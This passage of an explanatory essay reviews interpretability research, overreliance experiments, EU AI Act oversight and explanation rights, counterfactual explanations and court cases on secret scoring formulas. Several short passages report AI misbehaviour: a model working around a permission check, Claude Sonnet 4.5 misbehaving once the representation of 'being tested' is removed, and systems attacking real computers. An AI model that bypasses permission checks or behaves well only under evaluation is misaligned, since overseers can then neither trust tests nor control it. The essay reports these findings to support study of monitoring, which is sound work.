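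In their article on the results, Karvonen and colleagues write that their findings neither validate nor invalidate the practical use of such tools. Anyone who can run a model can test an edit directly and does not need a tool to predict the outcome. Anthropic uses the tools mainly where no such test is available, for example to find out whether a model realised it was being evaluated but did not say so. The behaviours it investigates are also more complicated than a mistake about a range of numbers, and the activations may represent them more clearly. In addition, investigators often focus on especially surprising output, which may be more informative than the average output in the experiment.

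Karvonen and colleagues consider it a bad sign that the tools failed on simple cases whose answers anyone can check. Many statements about what a model "believed" are useful only because they imply something about causes. For instance, an investigator might report that a model regarded its way around a permission check as legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would have respected the check had it considered the workaround illegitimate, and the tools did not help to predict that kind of behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations. They also suggest that reports should distinguish what investigators learned from the tool from what a reader could have learned from the conversation.

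Editing prompts can show that the names "max" and "min" cause Gemma to make mistakes, but not which training data taught it to rely on names. In the Russian case, changing "vodka" to "champagne" ruled out one cause in the prompt, but the developers still had to find the faulty pairs in the training data. However, an investigation with CHIVE costs only one or two dollars and measures the effect of each edit. For a behaviour that someone can reproduce, it makes sense to start with prompt edits and to use the activations when edits do not reveal the cause.

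### From complete explanations to practical ones

Two of the largest teams that study the inner workings of language models have changed their aims. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from seeking a near-complete understanding of a network's mechanisms, which still seemed far out of reach. The team now tries to solve specific safety problems with whatever method works.

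One group of researchers studied sparse autoencoders for much of 2024, measuring progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations from a small number of features. The error went down, but they could not say what this meant for any practical purpose. They learned more from practical tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on these features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Partly because of this experience, they now recommend testing each method on a task where success would be real evidence of progress. An autoencoder that reconstructed activations from false statements also supports this advice.

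Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, partly because it had become better at recognising them. When researchers found a direction in its activations that represented being tested and subtracted it, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. They did not need a full account of the network to discover that the original tests had made the model look better behaved than it was.

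Nanda and colleagues do not say that work on complete explanations should stop. One critic of their post replied that choosing projects by expected impact discourages the open-ended curiosity behind many important discoveries.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of neural networks, and now gives more attention to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in ways whose causes need investigating, including by attacking real computer systems. Another is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers who read only what the models write may miss faults.

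According to Lindsey, as models do more reasoning without writing it out, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect their activations directly. Anthropic already uses natural language autoencoders to audit models before release, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. But because the explanations they produce can be wrong, Anthropic tries to confirm their findings with independent methods before fully trusting them.

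## Helping people catch wrong outputs before acting on them

Developers can repair a model, but a doctor or recruiter using it can only decide how far to follow each diagnosis or score. Patients and applicants need the final decision to be right, so the combined reliability of the person and the system matters more than that of the system alone. An explanation improves this combined reliability if it helps the person reject wrong outputs without also rejecting too many right ones.

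### The accuracy of a team

Suppose a system gives yes-or-no advice, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Anyone who rejects the advice gives the opposite answer, so rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right decision. The accuracy of the team is then

team accuracy = a·p + (1 − a)·q

where a is the system's accuracy, p is the share of correct advice that the person accepts, and q is the share of wrong advice that the person rejects. The rate of overreliance, accepting an output when it is wrong, is 1 − q. The share of all advice that the person accepts is a·p + (1 − a)·(1 − q).

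The table gives three invented cases in which the system is right 80% of the time. Without an explanation, team accuracy is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.80.

| | p | q | Team accuracy | Advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.90 | 0.40 | 80% | 84% |
| Persuasive explanation | 0.95 | 0.10 | 78% | 94% |
| Checkable explanation | 0.95 | 0.70 | 90% | 82% |

The persuasive explanation raises acceptance by ten percentage points but lowers accuracy by two, while the checkable one lowers acceptance slightly and raises accuracy by ten points. A company that measured only how often users follow the advice would wrongly choose the persuasive one. The correlation Atf and Lewis found between explainability and trust has the same limitation, because it doesn't show whether explanations make users' decisions more accurate.

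Someone who accepted everything would also be right 80% of the time, so the person without an explanation adds nothing to this system, and the person with the persuasive explanation makes the results worse. A team beats the system alone only if the person catches wrong advice more often than they reject correct advice, that is, if (1 − a)·q is greater than a·(1 − p). This becomes harder as systems improve. Someone with the p and q of the checkable explanation would improve any system that is less than about 93% accurate, but would reduce the accuracy of a 99% accurate system to about 95%.

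When there are more than two possible answers, a person who rejects a wrong one must still find the right one. If they succeed with probability r, the second term becomes (1 − a)·q·r. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives an example with 1,000 possible labels for each image and a system that is right only 10% of the time. Two people, Avery and Blake, can always tell whether the system is right. Working alone, Avery is 80% accurate and Blake 50%, so with the system's help Avery reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%.

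Overreliance is not always a mistake. If a person is right 60% of the time and the system is right 99.999% of the time, the person should accept the system's advice when unsure, even though it will occasionally be wrong. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to judge people by whether accepting the advice was the better choice given what they knew, and to judge human-AI teams by their accuracy.

### Explanations compared with confidence scores

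Many early experiments found that people made better decisions when a system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the systems in these experiments were much more accurate than the people. In one experiment, people working alone recognised deceptive hotel reviews 51% of the time, people with the system's help 75%, and the system alone 87%. With a gap that large, an explanation would have raised people's accuracy even if it only persuaded them to agree with the system.

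Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, with about 100 in each group after screening. Some judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive or negative, and others answered 20 multiple-choice logic questions from a law school admission test. The system judged 84% of the reviews correctly and answered 65% of the logic questions correctly. Participants earned money for each correct answer, and those who judged reviews earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they could not reach by accepting all of the system's answers.

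Every group that had help saw the system's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the answer, and the researchers used LIME to find those words. For the logic questions, it was a short argument written by a person.

On beer reviews, people working alone were 82% accurate. People who saw the system's answer and confidence were 89% accurate, better than either people or the system alone, a result researchers call complementary performance. When people also saw highlights explaining the system's answer, they were 88% accurate. Explanations made no significant difference to team accuracy on any of the three tasks.

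This lack of an overall effect hid two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the system's answer did better when the answer was right and worse when it was wrong. In terms of the formula, p rose and q fell. On book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% on the reviews the system got wrong. Most people found those reviews easy, so they may have noticed the mistakes and learned to be wary of the system.

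The researchers also showed people the case for the second most likely answer whenever the system was unsure. People agreed with the system less often as a result, but the teams were not significantly more accurate. One difficulty is that the system was still right about 18 of the 25 reviews on which it was least confident, so people who doubted all of these answers would reject many correct ones. Replacing LIME's highlights with phrases chosen by a person did not significantly improve accuracy either, though it made the system more popular. On beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the human-chosen phrases rated the help useful, against 57% of those who saw only confidence scores.

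### The cost of checking

People may accept wrong advice because checking it is too much work. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by being right. Suppose a system estimates the calories in a photographed meal and explains its estimate with a list of ingredients. Estimating the calories in each ingredient takes about as much effort as estimating the meal from scratch, so the explanation doesn't save the user any work.

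Five studies with 731 people tested this idea. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated system that was right 80% of the time. The system explained its advice by highlighting a path from the start to the suggested exit. When the advice was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could discover the mistake.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance, and people also gave more correct answers. Solving a maze that large alone takes a lot of work, but following a highlighted path is fairly quick.

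The researchers then gave some people the same path in words ("left, up, right" and so on). The words contained as much information as the highlights, but people had to trace the path through the maze themselves. These people accepted more wrong advice than people who saw the highlights, and about as much as people who saw no explanation. In a small exploratory study, the researchers turned the highlighted path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

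Overreliance also fell when the bonus for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. In the last study, people chose between solving a maze with advice alone for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the second offer after each choice to estimate how much pay people would give up for the explanation. People gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

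These results are good evidence that overreliance is partly a choice and that better explanations can change it. But the mazes were unusually favourable to explanations because every wrong answer came with a visible fault, whereas a real system can give a convincing explanation of a mistake. The participants were also solving puzzles, which some of them enjoyed, rather than seeing patients one after another. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which doctors had no time to read explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

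### Explanations that let people verify an answer

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify an AI system's answer. Most explanations instead describe how the system reached it. This rarely settles whether the answer is right, because a system can make a mistake for sensible reasons or reach the right answer for bad ones. Someone who notices the bad reasons may then reject a correct answer. Even if they don't, they still have to solve the problem themselves to check the answer, so the explanation saves them no work.

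Two example systems explain their answers by highlighting text. One answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights an encyclopedia sentence containing this fact. A reader who trusts the encyclopedia can accept the answer without reading further. The other classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The highlights may show exactly which words led to the answer, but the reader cannot tell from them that the answer is wrong.

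Fok and Weld compare helpful explanations to solutions to mathematical problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, it can take a very long time to find out whether a network's points can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points match. But anyone can check a proposed colouring by looking at each connection once. A path through a maze can also be hard to find but easy to check.

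Whether an explanation lets people verify an AI's answer depends on the question. In a maze, if the suggested path runs through a wall, that path is wrong, but the exit may still be reachable by another route. If the question is which of three exits is closest, seeing a path to the suggested exit hardly helps, because another exit might be closer. Fok and Weld predict that seeing the shortest path to every exit would help people, but they did not test this.

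On this view, faithfulness matters less for a single decision than for repairing a model. A person who needs one correct answer can use any proof they can check, even if the system found the answer another way. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations are valuable for debugging and audits, and that they may help users learn a system's strengths and weaknesses over time.

As evidence, they classify 29 results from earlier experiments:

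| | Team beat both the person and the system | Team did so, but also without explanations | Team did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation allowed verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation did not allow verification | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The pattern is neat, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. At least one entry is also open to dispute. They count a quiz experiment among the five successes, but an earlier paper by Bansal and colleagues, which Fok and Weld co-wrote, lists it among the experiments in which the system would have done better alone. The test would be stronger if researchers classified the explanations before anyone ran the experiments.

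The maze studies support the argument and make it more precise. Written directions let people verify an exit as conclusively as a highlighted path does, yet they did not reduce overreliance. An explanation therefore has to make checking easy, not just possible. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating verification as a matter of degree.

The hiring experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues is a harder case, because people who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores even though the CVs could have exposed the errors. The researchers found this in an exploratory analysis, after their prediction that charts would make wrong scores more surprising was not supported. Fok and Weld could reply that a recruiter who notices a misread grade still doesn't know what the score should have been. The recruiter has to judge the applicant from scratch, with a wrong number already in mind.

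Fok and Weld admit that their theory may seem self-evident, but it matters for predictions that nobody can verify yet. Whether a defendant will be arrested again next year, for example, depends partly on things that have not happened. If the theory is right, explanations can do little to help a judge tell correct predictions of this kind from wrong ones. At most, they can occasionally reveal an obvious fault, such as a lung cancer detector's reliance on a mark outside the lung.

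### False trust in explanations by language models

Language models can write an explanation for any answer, including a wrong one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how such explanations affect people who mostly cannot check the answer themselves. The participants had finished high school, and the problems were mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight problems with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

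Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. The other four groups also saw, respectively, the model's written reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was correct, and arguments both for and against it. A separate model wrote these arguments after the answer was known.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Rated helpful |
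|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

The last column shows how often people said the explanation helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said this most often about the one-sided argument and least often about the actual reasoning, even though the one-sided argument came from a different model that was given no information about how DeepSeek R1 reached the answer. People who saw the one-sided argument also accepted more wrong answers than any other group, and were slightly worse at spotting errors than people who saw no explanation.

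It did not make them less accurate overall, because they also accepted many more of the correct answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. By this definition, however, false trust was highest without any explanation (47.3%), lower with the one-sided argument (43.9%) and lowest with arguments for and against (40.9%). The researchers suggest that the group without explanations did badly because it had so little information.

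Each group made only about 200 judgements, so differences in accuracy of up to about ten percentage points could easily be due to chance. The largest difference in the table is less than seven points. The arguments for and against look promising, since people who saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers and still accepted more correct ones than people who saw no explanation. A larger study would have to confirm this.

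The best kind of explanation also depends on the system's accuracy. If a system were right 80% of the time and people still accepted and rejected answers at the same rates, they would be about 68% accurate with the one-sided argument and 65% with arguments for and against. Both are below the 80% they would get by accepting every answer. In practice, people would probably accept more answers from a more accurate system.

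When people in the group that saw the written reasoning found it helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of them correctly. When they did not find it helpful, they accepted only 36% and judged 67% correctly. People's sense that they had understood the model was therefore a poor sign that its answer was right.

The experiment does not fit the verifiability argument perfectly. People who said they could not solve a problem judged 46.7% of the answers correctly with no explanation and 58.9% with the written reasoning. They may have been able to check steps they could not have found themselves, which would be partial verification. They may also have accepted more of the correct answers just because the reasoning looked competent.

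Other evidence suggests that it helps to give people something they can check outside the model, such as a source. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), cited by Palod and colleagues, found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources reduced reliance on incorrect answers, as did inconsistencies in the model's explanations.

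### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also ask people to commit to an answer before seeing the system's advice. People may then think about the problem for themselves and notice when the system is wrong. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar measures in *To Trust or to Think*, and found that they reduced overreliance. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. But Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that people also relied less on correct advice.

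*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2026) found that making a first decision before seeing an AI system's advice increased people's overreliance on it in the task tested, instead of reducing it. The 300 participants imagined working in a university's student support office and predicted whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. Half of them made a first decision before seeing the advice. The simulated system was right about 11 of the students, and people in a preliminary test had been about 70% accurate on their own.

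Half of the participants also saw explanations, which listed three facts about the student, such as grades or unpaid fees. The researchers chose the three facts that agreed most with the system's prediction, so the list could never include evidence against a wrong prediction. These explanations resemble the one-sided arguments that Palod and colleagues tested. They raised people's reported trust only when people had made a first decision, so a result may not hold when the work is organised differently.

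Spillner and colleagues also found that people's reported trust correlated only weakly with how often they followed the advice. A user survey therefore cannot replace directly measuring how many wrong outputs people catch.

### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes this kind of checking a legal requirement for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Article 14 obliges providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the overseers to:

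- understand what it can and cannot do, and detect when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically
- interpret its output correctly, for example with the help of interpretation tools
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

For some systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

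These duties do not apply yet. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes to the Act adopted by the European Parliament in June 2026 mainly bought time. The resulting regulation delayed the requirements for the Act's eight listed categories of high-risk use by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but did not change what the oversight duties require (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Other high-risk systems, mainly those that form part of regulated products, have until August 2028 to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

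In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 such policies and argued that they have two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people often cannot perform the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies make faulty systems seem acceptable, because officials can point to the person who supposedly checks each decision. That person may then take the blame for errors they had little chance of catching.

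The team formula shows why the power to override is not enough. In the invented case with the persuasive explanation, the overseer can reject any output but still lets 90% of the wrong ones through. Article 14 addresses this partly by requiring that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. But a warning can also make people more suspicious of a sound system, as it did for some groups in the dog classifier study by Adebayo and colleagues.

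Green's objection is stronger for some tasks than for others. The teams that judged beer reviews did better than either people or the system alone, and people solving large mazes caught more errors when they could see a path. Even in the hiring experiment, participants could partly tell wrong scores from correct ones. On a 100-point scale, they moved their ratings about 27 points away from wrong scores and 15 points away from correct ones, though moving away from correct scores made their ratings less accurate. The objection is strongest for predictions about what someone will do in future, such as repay a loan or commit a crime, because overseers cannot verify them at the time. Many of the Act's high-risk uses involve such predictions. Two of the 21 failures in Fok and Weld's table come from experiments by Green and Chen on pretrial detention and lending.

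Green proposes that before an institution adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using it and show evidence that its form of oversight works. In terms of the formula, the institution would have to measure p and q with realistic cases and the people who will oversee the system. If overseers catch about 40% of errors, it needs roughly 92 wrong outputs to estimate q to within ten percentage points. Finding that many would take about 460 ordinary cases with a system that is 80% accurate, and about 9,200 with one that is 99% accurate. Adding known errors to a set of test cases would be much quicker, though overseers might be more alert if they knew about the test.

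## Giving affected people grounds to contest a decision

Overseers will miss some errors, and sometimes only the person the decision is about can spot them. A loan officer who sees a record of a missed payment has no reason to doubt it, but the applicant knows whether they made the payment. Contestability, the ability of affected people to challenge a decision and have it corrected, lets organisations use this knowledge.

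A successful challenge corrects one decision. If the operator then finds and removes the cause of the error, the system also works better for people who never complained.

### From a refusal to a repair

The whole route has six steps:

1. The person learns of the decision, and that an automated system played a part in it.
2. They learn the grounds for it.
3. They find an error in those grounds.
4. They take the error to someone with the power to change the decision.
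5. That person or body corrects the decision.
6. The operator finds out what caused the error and repairs it.

An explanation provides the second step and helps with the third. The rest depends on institutions: a duty to notify people, an office or court that hears challenges, the authority to order a correction, and staff assigned to trace the cause.

The error in the third step may be one of fact, rule or relevance.

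- **Fact:** the data about the person are wrong, for example because a payment that someone else missed is on their record.
- **Rule:** the system does not apply the rule it should. A lender's policy may be to ignore missed payments from more than six years ago, while its software counts them.
- **Relevance:** the data are right and the software follows the policy, but a factor should not count in this case. Someone who moved house to escape a violent partner may lose points for a short time at their address.

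People can often recognise a factual error from what they know about their own lives. To recognise that the wrong rule was applied, they also need to know what the rule is supposed to be. Objecting that a factor is irrelevant requires an argument and a decision-maker who is free to depart from the score.

### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving people affected by a decision counterfactual explanations, which state what change to the input would have changed the output. These explanations were meant to help people understand the decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. None of these aims requires describing how the model works internally.

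Many different changes could alter a score, so the method looks for a small one. Whereas training adjusts the model's weights, this method keeps them fixed and adjusts the input:

arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ ( f(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual data, x′ is the altered data, f is the model, y′ is the score they would have needed, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The first term penalises altered data whose score misses the target. In practice, the operator solves the problem repeatedly with increasing values of λ until the score is close enough to the target.

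For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the typical gap between a person's value and the middle value. Dividing by it makes a change count as small if people often differ by that much. Adding up absolute differences, rather than their squares, tends to produce answers that change only one or two features, which are easier to read.

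Suppose a lender uses this formula and approves anyone who scores at least 2:

score = 0.05 × income in thousands − 0.8 × missed payments + 0.1 × years at address

An applicant earns 40,000, has one missed payment on record and has lived at the same address for four years. Their score is 2.0 − 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.6, so the lender refuses the loan. Any one of three changes would have got the loan approved.

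| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| Earn 48,000 | 2.4 − 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.0 |
| No missed payment | 2.0 − 0 + 0.4 = 2.4 |
| Eight years at the address | 2.0 − 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.0 |

Suppose the median absolute deviations are 10 for income, 1 for missed payments and 3 for years at the address. Missed payments must be a whole number, and any score of at least 2 is enough. Dividing each change by the median absolute deviation gives distances of 8/10 = 0.8 for the higher income, 1/1 = 1 for the missed payment and 4/3 = 1.33 for the longer residence. The higher income is the nearest counterfactual, so a lender that reports only the nearest one will tell the applicant that they needed to earn 48,000.

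This is true, but it gives the applicant nothing to dispute, because they do earn 40,000. "No missed payment" is just as true and far more useful, because this applicant has never missed one. They ask to see the record and find that the missed payment was someone else's with the same name. The lender deletes it, the score rises to 2.4 and the applicant gets the loan. If the lender then discovers that its software matches records by name alone, it can change the matching and correct other customers' files too.

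If incomes in the data varied less, with a median absolute deviation of 5, the higher income would be at a distance of 1.6 and the missed payment would be the nearest counterfactual. Whether the applicant hears about the false record therefore depends on how much other people's incomes vary.

Wachter and colleagues had this use in mind when they described counterfactuals as a way to help people check their data. This use also explains why they didn't model how the features affect one another. An entry for missed payments can be wrong on its own, so it makes sense to change only that entry. Assuming that one feature can change without affecting the others is riskier in advice about the future. If the applicant moves to a new town for a job that pays 48,000, their years at the address fall to zero and their score is 1.6 again.

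### Who chooses the counterfactual

Wachter and colleagues showed how much an explanation can depend on the distance measure. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then looked for changes to these inputs that would have given each student an average prediction. The table shows the changes for one black student whose prediction was below average.

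| | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual data | 3.3 | 28.0 | black |
| Squared differences, no scaling | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| Squared differences, scaled by spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| Absolute differences, scaled by median absolute deviation | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

The first counterfactual is useless, because nobody has a grade average of 5.3. Without scaling, the method treats one grade point and one exam point as equally large changes, though exam scores vary much more. The researchers also had to restrict race to its two coded values, because the method otherwise returned meaningless values between them. With unscaled squared differences, the credit applicant would likewise learn that they needed to have missed about half a payment.

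All three counterfactuals change the student's race, which shows that the prediction depended on it. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves a protected characteristic unchanged is not evidence that the characteristic was irrelevant. For white students, for example, the same network's final counterfactuals left race unchanged, although the network used it.

An operator that wants few complaints could choose counterfactuals that are true but give people nothing to dispute. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals, and suggest considering which features a person can change. That criterion is sensible for giving advice but poor for helping people contest a decision, because a lender that left out unchangeable features would never mention a missed payment from last year, even if the record of it was false.

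A stricter rule would require the operator to report every feature that could have reversed the decision by itself. For the credit formula, this takes three lines. But if a lender refuses anyone who has either of two problems, an applicant with both would get an empty list, because correcting one would not be enough. With hundreds of features, the list could be very long. The person therefore needs a copy of their data as well. That copy could contain tens of thousands of entries, and the counterfactuals suggest which ones to check first.

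### Secret formulas in Houston, Idaho and Arkansas

In three American cases, people tried to contest a score without knowing what it was based on. All three involved public bodies, which the Constitution requires to follow a fair procedure, known as due process, before taking away something such as a job or a benefit.

Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, SAS software that estimates a teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and used the ratings when deciding whether to keep teachers. SAS treated its equations and source code as trade secrets, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores from the information available. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge found that teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct, and allowed their due process claim to go to trial. The judge did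 not think SAS had to publish its secrets. If a public body cannot explain a score that leads to people losing their jobs, the remedy is to stop using it in that way. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

The case also shows how the fifth step can fail, since even a teacher who proved an error could not count on a correction. The district had told teachers that it could not correct one score by itself after the analysis was complete. It would have had to pay to rerun the analysis for every teacher, which might have changed other teachers' scores.

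Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. When many budgets fell sharply, the state refused to reveal the formula, partly on the grounds that it was a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued, and the court ordered the state to hand it over. In an ACLU interview, *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted in Idaho ACLU Case* (2017), the organisation's lawyer Richard Eppink said the disclosure showed that the state had built the formula on past records but had thrown out about two thirds of them because they contained data-entry errors or made no sense. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the judge held that the formula was so unreliable that it violated due process.

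*What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (Colin Lecher, *The Verge*, 2018) describes how Arkansas replaced nurses' judgement with an algorithm that sorted disabled people into groups and gave each group a number of hours of home care. The algorithm cut the care of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32, and the nurse who assessed her could not tell her why. When Legal Aid of Arkansas took the state to court, the case revealed that the company that wrote the software had used a version of the algorithm that ignored problems with diabetes, and had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. The cerebral palsy error affected hundreds of people, most of whom received too few hours.

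The Arkansas software applied rules its designers had not intended. Idaho's problem was more fundamental, because the formula itself was poorly founded. Recipients could not have found either fault by checking their own files. Finding them took lawyers, experts and courts that could make a state answer questions. None of the three systems was a large neural network. The obstacle in Houston and Idaho was secrecy rather than complexity, so even a readable formula would not have helped people who could not obtain it.

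A court can stop a system without judging its explanations. In the Arkansas case, a state judge barred the state from using the algorithm in 2018 because officials had adopted it without properly notifying the public.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people some of what the teachers in Houston lacked. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision if a contract requires it, the person has explicitly consented or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, people can get a copy of their data and, for such decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved".

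For years, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR created a right to an explanation. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that it did not. The regulation explicitly mentioned an explanation only in its preamble, which is not binding. They read Article 15 as requiring only a general description of the system, and they found no link in the text between the information people receive and the right to contest a decision.

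The main ruling on the question is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone operator had refused a contract worth €10 a month to a customer known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. When she asked for the reasons, the agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

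The operator had made the refusal, and the agency had only supplied a score. The same court had dealt with this situation in the SCHUFA case of 2023. It decided that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on it when deciding on a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Without this rule, a lender and an agency could divide the work so that neither owed the customer an explanation.

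The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. It also said that the main purpose of the information is to let people express their view and contest the decision, a connection that Wachter and colleagues had not found in the text. The agency therefore has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how it reached the result. If the score it sent her differs from the one behind the refusal, it must explain the difference.

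An expert appointed by the Austrian court had recommended giving CK the formula, the value of each factor for her, and a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation. The CJEU held that a complex formula alone is not enough, because most people could not understand it, and that a detailed description of every step is not enough either. It said the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the judgment does not specify which differences the agency must report. A court might accept "earn more" as an explanation even when the real problem was a false record. Her right to a copy of her data would then be the main safeguard.

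An agency can no longer refuse to explain a decision just because it believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret. It must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Someone independent can therefore inspect the formula even if the applicant cannot. The ruling also rejects an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk.

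What happens after a successful challenge is less clear. Wachter and colleagues distinguish four possibilities under Article 22. A person might make a new decision without the system, or make one after considering the system's score and the objection. The system might also make the new decision, with or without someone checking the data first. If a person starts from scratch, an explanation of the old score has little effect on the new decision. A new decision made by a person is also no longer solely automated, so the safeguards of Article 22 don't cover it.

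Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. According to the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right can apply even when a person makes the final decision. The system must belong to one of the Act's listed high-risk uses, other than critical infrastructure, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article gives no right to a new decision, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A contributor to AlgoSoc expects this last condition to limit the article's practical effect, since the GDPR already covers many of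 the same cases.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The dates in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* show that the delay to the oversight duties does not cover it, because it is in a different chapter of the Act. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are delayed along with those duties, until December 2027 for the listed uses, so an organisation might argue that it has no high-risk system to explain before then. The duty to tell people that such a system is involved in a decision about them is also delayed, so until then someone may have a right to an explanation under the Act without learning that the system was involved.

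The Council of the EU (2026) attributes the new dates partly to delays in setting up national authorities and partly to missing technical standards. The GDPR rights do not depend on this timetable. The European Commission has also proposed amendments to the GDPR, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they were still under negotiation.

### Can a post hoc explanation support a challenge?

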